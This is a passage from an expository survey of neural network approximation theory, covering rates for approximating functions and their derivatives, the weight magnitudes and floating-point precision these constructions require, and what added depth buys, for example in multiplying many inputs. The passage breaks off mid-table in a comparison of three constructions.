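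The inner weights don't have to depend on the target. Mhaskar (1996), in *Neural Networks for Optimal Approximation of Smooth and Analytic Functions*, obtained the rate N^(−r/d) for function values with a hidden layer fixed in advance. Li, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks*, give the form of Mhaskar's network:

g(x) = Σ a_j σ(h j·x + b), with j running over all vectors of d whole numbers from −m to m.

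The weight vectors form a grid with 2m + 1 values for each input, so there are (2m + 1)^d neurons. Along one axis, 2m + 1 equally spaced weights are enough for a finite difference of any order up to 2m. The grid can therefore produce every monomial with no exponent above 2m. Mhaskar approximates the target with products of Chebyshev polynomials, expands these into monomials and replaces each monomial with its finite difference. The polynomial's coefficients depend linearly on the target, and so do the outer weights a_j.

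Once m is fixed, one sufficiently small step size h works for every target whose r derivatives are bounded by 1, though it may have to be extremely small. Although no single h works for all polynomials, fixing m fixes the degree, and the bound on the derivatives also bounds the polynomial's coefficients.

The grid uses more neurons than necessary. With m = 5 and three inputs, it has 1,331 neurons, but there are only 286 monomials of total degree at most 10. With ten inputs, it has about 26 billion neurons, but there are only 184,756 such monomials. For fixed d, the excess changes the constant but not the exponent.

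Mhaskar's rate covers only the function's values. Li and colleagues prove a rate that also covers derivatives, N^(−(r−k)/d), again with inner weights fixed in advance. They measure the error in a Sobolev norm based on root-mean-square averages, and assume that σ is analytic and that its Taylor coefficients at zero shrink no faster than geometrically. Reaching error ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−d/(r−k)) neurons, the same count as before. For tanh and one input, they prove the same rate for networks in which every inner weight is 1 and only the biases differ.

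The same exponent also holds for ReLU neurons, which aren't smooth. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, prove that shallow ReLU networks with large enough weights achieve a rate of N^(−(r−1)/d) when first derivatives must match, as long as r is less than (d + 3)/2.

### An older and much larger estimate

Some papers give far larger neuron counts for shallow networks. *Simultaneous approximation of a smooth function and its derivatives* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2022) gives about ε^(−2(d+1)). For three inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million neurons, compared with about 32 from ε^(−d/(r−k)) when r − k = 2.

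*Simultaneous L_p-approximation order for neural networks* (Xu and Cao, 2005) gives the larger figure. Its network has (K + 1) · C(K + d, d) neurons, which is of order K^(d+1). If the derivatives to be matched don't change too abruptly, the error is of order 1/√K, and additional smoothness doesn't improve this bound. An error of ε therefore requires K to be about ε^(−2), which gives ε^(−2(d+1)) neurons.

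Xu and Cao's upper bound on the error of their networks shows that ε^(−2(d+1)) neurons are sufficient. Belomestny and colleagues write that a shallow network must have at least this many, but the bound does not show that they are necessary. For smoother targets, the 2026 theorem on fixed hidden layers shows that far fewer are enough, so the comparison makes shallow networks look worse than they are. The rate that Belomestny and colleagues prove for deep networks, ε^(−d/(r−k)), has the same exponent as the one for shallow networks.

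### Rates that don't depend on the number of inputs

Another way to avoid the curse is to approximate a smaller class of functions. Andrew Barron did this for function values in 1993. *Degree of Approximation Results for Feedforward Networks Approximating Unknown Mappings* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and colleagues, 1994) did it for derivatives as well. Its error shrinks like N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for any number of inputs. *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* removes that factor and covers more activation functions.

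The targets are functions whose Fourier transform f̂ satisfies

∫ (1 + |ω|)^(k+1) |f̂(ω)| dω < ∞.

This integral, called the Barron norm of f, is small when f consists mainly of low-frequency waves. It weights high-frequency waves more heavily when the network has to match more derivatives.

The proof uses random sampling instead of polynomials. As in the 1990 proof, each wave is a continuous sum of neurons, so f is one too. If the Barron norm is finite, we can rescale this sum into an average over a probability distribution of neurons, each multiplied by a bounded coefficient. We then draw N neurons at random from the distribution and average them. As in an opinion poll, the typical error shrinks like 1/√N. The derivatives behave the same way, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Since a random draw achieves this error on average, at least one choice of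 N neurons does at least as well. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about (C/ε)² neurons, where C is proportional to the Barron norm. This is a root-mean-square error, so the result doesn't bound the largest error, which is what the C^k norm measures.

When r − k = 2 and ε = 0.01, the polynomial count for ten inputs is 10 billion, while (1/ε)² is 10,000. For the same r − k but fewer than four inputs, the polynomial count has the smaller exponent.

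The number of inputs can still matter through C. Suppose f is a product of ten one-variable functions, one for each input, and ∫|ĝ| = 2 for each factor g. These integrals multiply, so the Barron norm of f is at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the bound on the number of neurons grows by a factor of about a million. By contrast, the corresponding integral for a single wave cos(w·x) depends only on the length of w.

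A function with enough derivatives has a finite Barron norm, but the number needed depends on d. For k = 0, *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* states that d/2 + 2 derivatives are enough, which is seven for ten inputs. But for a target that smooth, the polynomial count is ε^(−10/7), which grows more slowly than ε^(−2). Random sampling helps most with rougher targets that happen to have a small Barron norm, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a function from an application is one of them.

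Sampling also works for ordinary smoothness classes, but it doesn't avoid the curse of dimensionality there. Maiorov and Meir (2000), in *On the near optimality of the stochastic approximation of smooth functions*, drew neurons at random from a representation based on the Radon transform. For function values, they came arbitrarily close to the exponent r/d.

### Could a cleverer method use fewer neurons?

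Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method that describes the target f with N adjustable numbers, neural networks included, can improve on the exponent r/d if those numbers depend continuously on f. Continuity here means that a small change in f never makes the numbers jump.

The proof idea also works for derivatives. Divide the unit cube into M^d small cubes and place a smooth bump in each. If all derivatives up to order r must stay below 1, the bumps can be about M^(−r) high, and their k-th derivatives can be about M^(−(r−k)) in size. Multiply each bump by a number between −1 and 1, add the results, and consider all the sums for which at least one of these numbers is 1 or −1. These functions form the surface of an M^d-dimensional cube, which is homeomorphic to a sphere.

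Now suppose that N is smaller than M^d. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that a continuous map from such a sphere to lists of N numbers must send some pair of opposite points to the same list. So some function f and its negative −f receive the same weights and hence the same network g. Since g can't be close to both, its error for one of them is at least the norm of f, which is of order M^(−(r−k)). Choosing M^d just above N gives a lower bound of order

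N^(−(r−k)/d).

Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so counting neurons instead of parameters changes only the constant. The polynomial argument attains this exponent. Mhaskar's network satisfies the assumption because its inner weights are fixed and its outer weights depend linearly on the target.

Kůrková and Vogt studied approximation by a finite union of finite-dimensional spaces, such as all networks that use N neurons from a finite stock. They proved that no continuous method can stay within any fixed distance of the best approximation for every target, so requiring continuity rules out any method that always finds the best network, or nearly the best. Mhaskar and Micchelli wrote in 1993 that reaching an error of order 1/n for functions of d variables with a bounded gradient takes at least about n^d neurons, whatever the activation function, but this claim is too strong if the method need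 not be continuous.

For the activation functions people use, though, choosing the weights discontinuously can improve on the rate N^(−r/d) by at most a logarithmic factor. This follows from a lower bound of order (N log N)^(−r/d) on the error in the function's values, which Maiorov and Meir proved for logistic and piecewise polynomial σ without assuming that the weights depend continuously on the function being approximated.

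### Activation functions built to beat the bound

If we can instead design σ ourselves, a single neuron can be enough for functions of one input. There are countably many polynomials with rational coefficients, so we can list them as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. We define σ as p₀ on [0, 1], a shifted copy of p₁ on [2, 3], a shifted copy of p₂ on [4, 5], and so on, with smooth connections in between. Then σ(x + 2m) equals p_m(x) for x between 0 and 1. Hutter uses this construction to approximate values, but it also works for derivatives, because polynomials with rational coefficients are dense in the C^k norm. One neuron with inner weight 1 can therefore approximate every C^k function on [0, 1], and only its bias depends on the target.

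The bias can't depend continuously on the target. Better and better approximations to x/3, such as 0.3x, 0.33x and 0.333x, lie at widely separated places along σ. Moving the bias gradually from one to the next takes the network through many unrelated polynomials.

Each neuron in a network with one hidden layer is a ridge function. Hutter cites a proof by Vitaly Maiorov that for d ≥ 2 inputs the error in the values is at least of order N^(−r/(d−1)) for some targets, whatever σ is. A specially built σ attains this rate. A neuron with this σ can reproduce any one-variable polynomial, so only the number of directions matters, which is why the exponent has d − 1 instead of d. For polynomials of degree 10, that number is 66 with three inputs and 92,378 with ten.

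Two hidden layers remove even this limit for function values. Pinkus and Maiorov (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, proved that with one special S-shaped activation function, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. The proof relies on Andrei Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which writes any continuous function on the cube as

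f(x) = Σ g(λ₁φᵢ(x₁) + … + λ_dφᵢ(x_d)), with i running from 1 to 2d + 1.

Only g depends on f. The first layer of neurons approximates the functions φᵢ, and the second approximates g. Hutter gives (4d + 3)(2d + 1) neurons for the first layer and 4d + 3 for the second, or 903 and 43 for ten inputs. But the φᵢ are very irregular, so this construction doesn't control derivatives.

Li, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, proved the first fixed-size theorem that includes derivatives. One of their activation functions equals t/(1 − t) for t ≤ 0 and is a triangle wave for t > 0. If the target has bounded second derivatives, a network of these neurons can approximate its values and first derivatives to any accuracy, with at most 4^d(5d² + 8d + 3) neurons per layer and depth at most 2d + 5. With a smooth activation function in place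 of the triangle wave, a similar theorem holds for derivatives of every order if the target has one more derivative than the network must match.

| Inputs d | Neurons per layer, at most | Depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7 |
| 3 | 4,608 | 11 |
| 10 | about 611 million | 25 |

These sizes don't depend on ε, but they grow exponentially with d. For targets with a suitable Kolmogorov-type structure, the width can instead grow in proportion to d.

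A triangle wave is useful here because it lets a single weight store a great deal of information. If the numbers t₁, …, t_M are suitably chosen, then for any list of M values between 0 and 1, some large weight w makes the wave's values at wt₁, …, wt_M as close to the list as we like. *Neural network approximation*, by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, describes the sets of functions that networks can produce as having a space-filling character, which improves approximation but reduces numerical stability. As ε shrinks, a fixed-size network needs increasingly precise weights instead of more neurons.

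## How large and how precise must the weights be?

The three-neuron softplus network for x² has outer weights 4/h², −8/h² and 4/h², and its error on [−1, 1] is about h²/24. An error of ε therefore requires outer weights of about 1/(6ε) and −1/(3ε). For an error of one millionth, these are about 167,000 and −333,000.

The weights are so large because the output is a small difference between large numbers. At h = 0.01 and x = 1, the three terms are 27,926.387, −55,451.774 and 27,526.387, which add up to about 1. The output is therefore sensitive to small changes in the weights. Raising one outer weight from 40,000 to 40,000.04, a change of one part in a million, shifts the output by about 0.028, which is nearly 7,000 times the network's original error.

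### Rounding limits the accuracy

A computer stores only a limited number of digits. The rounding unit u, the largest relative error from rounding a number, is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Softplus values near 0.69 are off by roughly u, and so is the combination s(hx) − 2s(0) + s(−hx). Multiplying by 4/h² turns this into an error of about 4u/h², so the total error is roughly

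h²/24 + 4u/h².

The first term is the truncation error, which comes from the higher terms of the Taylor expansion.

| h | Largest outer weight (absolute value) | Truncation error | Rounding error, double precision | Rounding error, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 8 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2 |
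| 0.0001 | 800 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 |

The total error falls and then rises as h shrinks. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), a paper on networks that solve differential equations, describes the same V-shaped curve for finite differences in general. For this network, the two errors are equal when h = (96u)^(1/4), which is about 0.0003 in double precision and 0.05 in single precision. Each error is then about 4 × 10⁻⁹ in double precision and 10⁻⁴ in single precision, and the network can't get much closer to x² than that. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the rounding error depends on x, the order of the additions and how accurately the software computes softplus.

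Beyond that point the output soon becomes useless. With h = 0.0001, the combination of softplus values should be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, but neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.69 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The computed combination is therefore either zero or much too large, and the network outputs either 0 or a number of magnitude 24 or more.

Rounding affects the derivatives less than the values. Differentiating a neuron in x multiplies it by its inner weight, which is h or −h here, so the rounding error is about 4u/h in the slope and about u in the second derivative. In double precision, h = 0.00017 keeps the errors in the value and both derivatives below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This assumes we differentiate the network's formula. Estimating its slope from its outputs at nearby points would magnify the rounding error again.

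Other networks don't have this limit. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks computing entirely in floating-point arithmetic can exactly match the rounded values of any target function on the cube [−1, 1]^d. This holds even if σ(t) = t, because rounding makes the arithmetic nonlinear. But the theorem only covers values at the finitely many inputs a computer can represent, so it doesn't extend to derivatives.

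### Higher powers

For x^p, the finite difference divides by h^p. The truncation error is still of order h², but the rounding error is now of order u/h^p. The two are comparable when h is about u^(1/(p+2)), which is also the optimal step size in *Derivative Computation in PINNs* for a p-th derivative. The best attainable error is then about

u^(2/(p+2)).

For p = 1 the exponent is 2/3, which agrees with the analysis of numerical differentiation in *Computational Number Theory in Relation with L-Functions* (2018). The table omits constants that depend on p and σ.

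| Power | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x² | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x³ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| x⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.009 |
| x¹⁰ | 0.002 | 0.06 |

Tanh neurons with zero bias do somewhat better, because their outputs are of order h and so have smaller rounding errors. For the cube network [3 tanh(hx/2) − tanh(3hx/2)]/h³, the rounding error is of order u/h² instead of u/h³, and the best error is about 10⁻⁸ in double precision.

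De Ryck and colleagues give an explicit bound on the weights for tanh. They approximate all odd powers up to x^s on [−M, M], with their derivatives up to a chosen order, using one layer of (s + 1)/2 neurons. For an error of ε, the weights grow at most in proportion to

ε^(−s/2) · (2(s + 2)√(2M))^(s(s+3))

for small ε and large s. The first factor comes from dividing by h^s, since ε is proportional to h². Improving the accuracy a hundredfold therefore multiplies the bound by 1,000 for s = 3 and by a billion for s = 9. The second factor doesn't depend on ε and is very loose. For s = 3 and M = 1 it is about 5 × 10²⁰, but the cube network has an error of about 0.01 in value with outer weights of only 3,000 and −1,000.

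Gühring and Raslan (2020), in *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces*, show that for general activation functions the weights for x^p are at most a constant times ε^(−p), which corresponds to an error of order h instead of h². They assume less smoothness, requiring only p + 1 continuous derivatives of σ near the bias.

For shallow tanh networks that approximate the product of d inputs to within ε, De Ryck and colleagues give a bound on the size of the weights that grows like ε^(−d/2). With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁰, ignoring constants. They wanted such bounds partly because standard estimates of how well a network performs on new data depend on the size of its weights.

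### A fixed number of neurons

The weights must grow without bound whenever softplus networks with a fixed number of neurons come arbitrarily close to x² on [−1, 1], whether or not the networks are built from finite differences. Suppose the weights stayed bounded. Then some sequence of these networks would have convergent weights and errors tending to zero, and the network with the limiting weights would equal x² on the interval. Both functions are analytic, so they would be equal on the whole line. This is impossible because a softplus network grows at most linearly.

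Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that if networks of a fixed size converge to a function that no network of that size computes exactly, at least one weight must go to infinity. This holds for any continuous σ and any Sobolev norm. They also observed weights growing as they trained networks on such functions.

We can also ask which functions a fixed number of neurons can approximate to any accuracy. Kůrková (1996), in *Trade-off Between the Size of Weights and the Number of Hidden Units*, starts from an example by Girosi and Poggio with two logistic neurons:

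n[σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)].

As n grows, the biases merge, the outer weights go to ±∞, and the network converges to σ′(x), the derivative of a neuron with respect to its bias. The Taylor construction approximates derivatives with respect to the inner weight in the same way, and its neurons merge at w = 0.

A Taylor expansion shows why derivatives appear. Let φ(y) be a neuron with one adjustable parameter y, and suppose several neurons have parameters yⱼ that converge to the same y. Then

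Σ aⱼφ(yⱼ) = φ(y) Σ aⱼ + φ′(y) Σ aⱼ(yⱼ − y) + φ″(y) Σ aⱼ(yⱼ − y)²/2 + …

If the outer weights aⱼ stay bounded, only the first Taylor term can be nonzero in the limit, and the limit is another neuron. If the weights grow while Σ aⱼ stays bounded, later terms can also be nonzero. In Girosi and Poggio's example, Σ aⱼ is 0 and Σ aⱼ(yⱼ − y) is 1, so the limit is φ′(y).

Kůrková proves that every finite combination of such derivatives, of any order and in any of the parameters, is a limit of networks of some fixed size. To obtain a derivative of order p, the outer weights grow like nᵖ while the parameters of the merging neurons lie about 1/n apart. The converse, that there are no other limits, needs two assumptions. First, the inner weights and biases must converge, and the outer weights must grow no faster than a power of the inverse distance between those inner parameters and their limit, so that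 the expansion ends after finitely many terms. Second, no nontrivial finite combination of neurons and their parameter derivatives may be zero, since otherwise terms that grow without bound could cancel and leave an unknown remainder.

The second assumption fails for neurons with w = 0, because they are all constants and can cancel one another. The Taylor construction merges its neurons at w = 0, so the converse doesn't apply to it. The first half does apply, and Kůrková uses it to explain why p + 1 neurons are enough for x^p. With tanh, these derivatives are sums of monomials multiplied by polynomials in tanh(w·x + b). When w = 0, the tanh factors are constants, so the derivatives reduce to ordinary polynomials.

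How closely a network approximates a derivative doesn't determine how large its weights must be. Mahan and colleagues show that the error of the two-neuron difference is at most a constant divided by n. But placing the biases at ±1/(2n) reduces the error to order 1/n² for a logistic σ, with the same outer weights.

### Using more neurons instead

Additional neurons can also reduce the weights. Five softplus neurons with inner weights −2h, −h, 0, h and 2h can cancel the x⁴ term as well:

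[−s(2hx) + 16s(hx) − 30s(0) + 16s(−hx) − s(−2hx)]/(3h²) = x² − h⁴x⁶/90 + …

With h = 0.1, the error on [−1, 1] is about a millionth, and the largest outer weight is 1,000 in absolute value. The three-neuron network needs an outer weight of about 300,000 for the same accuracy. According to Kůrková, Hornik proved that for analytic, non-polynomial σ, density holds even if the inner weights and biases must stay below an arbitrarily small bound. We can bound the outer weights too, by replacing a neuron of outer weight 40,000 with 40,000 copies of outer weight 1, but this does not reduce the cancellation.

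For Mhaskar's fixed hidden layer, Li and colleagues derived an explicit step size h guaranteed to work for analytic σ and one input, with 2m + 1 neurons. It shrinks roughly like m^(−m), mainly because of a factor 1/√((2m + 2)!). That factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for m = 5, 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for m = 10 and 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for m = 20. With h near 3 × 10⁻²⁶ and a bias of 0.5, double precision rounds the inputs to all 41 neurons to the same number, so their outputs are identical.

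Li and colleagues point out that this step size is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger one may work, as it did in the earlier example with the exponential activation function.

Their own solution is to spread the inner weights over a fixed interval. They use the cosines of angles spaced roughly evenly between 0 and π, scaled to the interval. This places the weights closer together near the ends, as in Chebyshev's polynomial approximation, and prevents the large oscillations that evenly spaced points can cause.

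For a fixed x, they treat σ(wx) as a function of w and fit a polynomial in w to its values at the m chosen weights. Differentiating the fitted polynomial p times at w = 0 gives a weighted sum of the m neurons that approximates σ^(p)(0)x^p. Because σ is analytic, the error shrinks geometrically as m grows, even though the weights stay spread out. This works for p up to a small fixed fraction of m, which is enough to match Mhaskar's rate. In their tanh networks, where only the biases differ, they spread the biases in the same pattern. A change of variables then turns the neurons into simple fractions, and the same argument applies.

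The theorem bounds the approximation error and keeps the inner weights and biases in fixed intervals, but it doesn't bound the outer weights. Li and colleagues leave open how sensitive the resulting systems of equations are to small errors.

Some targets require enormous outer weights if the inner weights are kept small. Let g be a tanh network with one input and inner weights between −1 and 1, and let A be the sum of the absolute values of its outer weights. A classical bound for analytic functions gives a polynomial of degree n within 18A/3ⁿ of the slope g′ on [−1, 1]. Suppose g approximates x|x| with a slope error of at most 0.01. The best polynomial of degree 50 misses the true slope, 2|x|, by about 0.0112, so every polynomial of that degree misses g′ by at least 0.0012. Hence 18A/3⁵⁰ is at least 0.0012, and A is at least about 5 × 10¹⁹, however many neurons the network has. Double precision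 keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding errors would make the result useless. The bound also applies to the 29 tanh neurons that were enough for this target in the previous section.

Larger inner weights avoid the problem. The bell-shaped functions of Cardaliaguet and Euvrard can reach the same slope error with several hundred bells about 0.01 wide. Their inner weights are in the hundreds, but all their outer weights are below 1, so there is no severe cancellation.

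### Counting the bits

Gühring and Raslan measure precision by the number of bits needed to store each weight. A network with M adjustable weights of B bits each can compute at most 2^(MB) different functions. The cube has room for N of the bumps from the previous section, where N is about ε^(−d/(r−k)). Choosing a sign for each bump gives 2^N targets, no two of which are close enough to share an approximation within ε. The total number of bits, MB, must therefore grow at least like ε^(−d/(r−k)), and in a network of fixed size, so must the number of bits per weight.

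In the Taylor construction, the outer weights for x^p are of order ε^(−p/2) and must be accurate to about ε, so each needs roughly (p/2 + 1) · log₂(1/ε) bits. That is about 53 bits for x² at ε = 10⁻⁸, which is the precision of a double-precision number, and about 120 bits for x¹⁰ at ε = 10⁻⁶. For most targets, the polynomial degree must also rise as ε shrinks, so the bits per weight grow faster than log(1/ε).

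Gühring and Raslan avoid this growth by dividing the cube into small patches and using a polynomial of fixed degree on each. A constant times log₂(1/ε) bits per weight is then enough, and for many activation functions the number of nonzero weights is close to the minimum given by the counting argument. Their networks multiply each polynomial by a bump function that confines it to its patch, which requires more than one hidden layer. In some deeper networks, every weight lies between −1 and 1.

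## What does depth add?

The density theorems need only one hidden layer, and they don't establish whether more layers would reduce the number of neurons needed. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next, so it computes a composition of shallow networks. Before using several layers to approximate derivatives, we need to know that small errors in each layer stay small in the composition.

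### Composition preserves closeness in C^k

Take a composition f(g(x)) of two smooth functions, and replace f and g with approximations F and G. By the chain rule, the slopes of the two compositions differ by

[f′(g) − f′(G)]·g′ + [f′(G) − F′(G)]·g′ + F′(G)·[g′ − G′].

The first term is small because f′ is continuous and G is close to g. The second is small because F′ is close to f′, and the third because G′ is close to g′. G can slightly overshoot the range of g, so F has to be close to f on a slightly larger region. Higher derivatives of the composition are finite sums of products of derivatives of f and g, and every factor converges. Therefore, if F and G converge to f and g in the C^k norm, F(G(x)) converges to f(g(x)) in the same norm. If f has one more bounded derivative than we need to match, the error is at most a constant times the errors in F and G. That constant depends on the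 derivatives of f and g, so a steep f magnifies errors in G.

For example, feeding the three-neuron softplus network for x² into a second copy of itself gives

x⁴ − h²(x⁶/12 + x⁸/24) + …

On [−1, 1], the leading errors are h²/8 in value, 5h²/6 in slope and 29h²/6 in the second derivative. These are about 3, 5 and 10 times the errors for x², but they still shrink like h². Ten copies of the squaring network in a row approximate x^1024 with 30 neurons, while a finite difference in one layer takes 1,025.

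If σ is in C^k and σ′(b) isn't zero for some b, density in C^k also carries over from one hidden layer to any fixed number of them. The finite difference for x lets a neuron copy a value into the next layer, with an error that vanishes in the C^k norm as the step size goes to zero. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, make the same remark about function values.

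### Multiplying twenty numbers

The product of n inputs is the standard example of how depth can reduce the number of neurons needed. The mixed finite difference from the Taylor construction uses 2ⁿ neurons in one layer, one for each choice of signs, which is 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, instead multiply the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Each multiplication takes four neurons, so the 19 multiplications for 20 inputs take 76 neurons in five layers. A few more neurons are needed to copy two intermediate results that have no partner in their layer.

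Most of the saving in neurons comes from adding the second layer. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, by Rolnick and Tegmark, treats intermediate depths by multiplying the numbers in larger groups, using 2^b neurons for a group of b numbers.

| Hidden layers | How to group the 20 inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 20 at once | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | five groups of four, then the five results | 112 |
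| 3 | ten pairs, then groups of three, three and four, then the three results | 80 |
| 5 | pairs in every layer | 76, plus copying |

With L hidden layers, this method takes at most n^((L−1)/L) · 2^(n^(1/L)) neurons, up to a constant factor. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no method can improve on the exponent n^(1/L) by more than a constant factor. They trained tanh networks of various widths and depths to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2, and the width needed for a small error fell with depth roughly in line with the formula.

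Depth also makes the weights smaller. With softplus, zero biases and h = 0.01, the one-layer network has outer weights of about 3 × 10²⁶, because it divides by h²⁰. When all the inputs are 1, its output is off by about 0.014. Multiplying in pairs needs weights of at most 10,000, and the error is about 0.0003. (Two softplus neurons can copy a value exactly, because s(t) − s(−t) = t.)

### What the lower bound assumes

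Lin and colleagues also prove that one hidden layer can't multiply n inputs with fewer than 2ⁿ neurons. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The Taylor coefficients of σ at zero are all nonzero up to degree n.
- The neurons have no biases.
- The network's Taylor expansion agrees exactly with the product up to degree n.

Without the first assumption, fewer neurons can be enough. If σ(t) = t², two neurons can compute xy as a difference of two squares, instead of four. Softplus has no odd powers above t in its expansion, so 524,288 zero-bias neurons are enough for 20 inputs, half the number in the theorem. The saving can't go much further, though, because Rolnick and Tegmark still obtain a lower bound of 184,756 neurons for 20 inputs when the Taylor expansions must agree and only the coefficient of degree n has to be nonzero.

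They also state the 2ⁿ bound for uniform approximation, where a fixed number of neurons has to achieve every error ε > 0. Here they assume that the Taylor coefficients of σ are nonzero up to degree 2n. Their proof takes for granted that when a network's values converge to the product, its Taylor coefficients converge too. Ripples show that this can fail, and there is a simple counterexample to the theorem itself. Let σ(t) = t² + sin(t + 1), whose Taylor coefficients at zero are all nonzero. Then

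[σ(w(x + y)) − σ(w(x − y))]/(4w²)

differs from xy by at most 1/(2w²). Two neurons can therefore approximate xy to any accuracy, although the theorem requires four.

The first derivatives of this network converge as w grows, but its second derivatives don't. If convergence in the C^(2n) norm near zero were required, the Taylor coefficients up to degree 2n would also have to converge, and the proof would be correct. For 20 inputs, the bound of 2²⁰ neurons therefore holds if the network has to match the derivatives up to order 40 as well as the values. The bound still covers only networks without biases.

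### Polynomial activation functions and narrow networks

A shallow network with a polynomial σ can't go beyond the degree of σ, but every further layer multiplies the degree. With σ(t) = t², for example, two layers compute x³ exactly. The first computes (x + 1)² and (x − 1)², and weighted sums of these give both x and x². The second uses

x³ = [(x² + x)² − (x² − x)²]/4.

With enough layers, these networks can compute every polynomial exactly. Since polynomials are dense in C^k, so are the networks, and the second step of the two-step argument is no longer needed.

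For a general polynomial σ of degree m ≥ 2, *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* stacks single neurons to obtain a one-variable polynomial of degree m², m³ and so on. It then applies the usual finite differences with that polynomial as the activation function, which gives every monomial up to its degree. The paper proves density only for function values, but the finite differences also converge in C^k. If σ is affine, a network of any depth computes only an affine function.

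Kidger and Lyons fix the width of the layers and let the depth grow. For continuous, non-polynomial σ with a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point, d + 2 neurons per layer are enough to approximate any continuous function of d inputs. In each layer, d neurons copy the inputs, one computes the next neuron of a shallow network, and one keeps a running total. A shallow network with ten inputs and 1,000 neurons becomes about 1,000 layers of 12 neurons, so the deep network is narrower but has about 12 times as many neurons.

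A polynomial σ may need one more neuron per layer, and the proof is harder because there is no shallow network to copy. Kidger and Lyons start from a polynomial approximation to the target and rearrange it so that the network never stores more than a few intermediate results. They prove density only for function values and don't work out how the depth grows as the error shrinks. For non-polynomial σ in C^k, their construction also approximates derivatives, since copying and composition preserve closeness in C^k.

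### Gluing local polynomials together

The original two-step argument uses one polynomial for the whole region, and its degree has to rise as ε shrinks. Many later proofs instead use local polynomials of fixed degree. They divide the unit cube into patches of side 1/M and approximate f on each patch by a Taylor polynomial of degree r − 1, where r is the number of derivatives f has. The error is of order M^(−r) in value and M^(−(r−k)) in the k-th derivatives.

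The pieces don't quite meet at the edges of the patches, so we have to blend them smoothly. A partition of unity does this. It is a set of bump functions φᵢ, one for each patch, that add up to 1 everywhere and vanish away from their own patches. If pᵢ is the local polynomial, then

f − Σ φᵢpᵢ = Σ φᵢ(f − pᵢ).

Narrow bumps have slopes of order M, but this doesn't spoil the approximation. The derivative of φᵢ(f − pᵢ) is φᵢ′(f − pᵢ) + φᵢ(f′ − pᵢ′). In the first term, a slope of order M multiplies an error of order M^(−r), which gives M^(−(r−1)), the same order as the second term. Higher derivatives work the same way, with an error of order M^(−(r−k)) in the kth derivative. There are about M^d patches, so an error of ε requires on the order of ε^(−d/(r−k)) neurons.

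Depth is useful here because the network has to multiply d one-variable bumps to form a bump in d dimensions, then multiply the result by the local polynomial.

Smooth neurons can only approximate the one-variable bumps. For example, the difference of two shifted logistic neurons is a bump with small tails. Gühring and Raslan reduce the tails by making the neurons steeper, which also makes the derivatives larger. If the tails shrink exponentially with steepness, as they do for softplus, slightly steeper neurons are enough and the approximation rate barely changes. For some other activation functions, the tails shrink only like a power of the steepness, and the proof covers at most first derivatives. The squared ReLU and higher powers avoid the problem because they can form exact bumps.

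### Three constructions

Gühring and Raslan treat a wide range of activation functions in this way. For softplus, they prove the rate ε^(−d/(r−k)) for k = 0 and k = 1. For k ≥ 2, the exponent is larger by an arbitrarily small amount.

De Ryck and colleagues need only two hidden layers of tanh neurons. The first computes the monomials and the one-variable bumps, and the second multiplies them for each patch. With three inputs, r = 4 and M = 10, the first layer has at most 147 neurons and the second at most 315,000. If the fourth derivatives of f are at most 1, the theorem guarantees an error of about 0.002 in value, but its bound on the error in the slopes is several hundred, which is too large to be useful. The bound on the weights is also enormous, growing like M^(d(d+r²+k²)/2), or M³⁰ in this example with k = 1.

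Belomestny and colleagues keep every weight between −1 and 1. They use ReQU, for which σ(t) + σ(−t) equals t² exactly, so the four-neuron multiplication is exact too. They replace Taylor polynomials with splines, which are piecewise polynomials that join smoothly, and their networks compute these splines exactly. When the construction needs a large factor, the network builds it from smaller numbers, for example by adding K ones to get K or by squaring 2 four times to get 65,536. For three inputs and r = 4, the construction takes 20 hidden layers for any ε, unless the target is extremely large.

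Such small weights don't rule out cancellation, because a network can still multiply a small difference by a large number it has computed. The explicit error bound is also very loose. In the same example with K pieces per input, the bound on the error in the values of a target of size 1 is about 10¹⁵/K⁴, which drops below 1 only when K exceeds about 5,800.

| | Gühring and Raslan | De Ryck and colleagues | Belomestny and colleagues |
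|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | many, including softplus and powers of the ReLU | tanh | ReQU |
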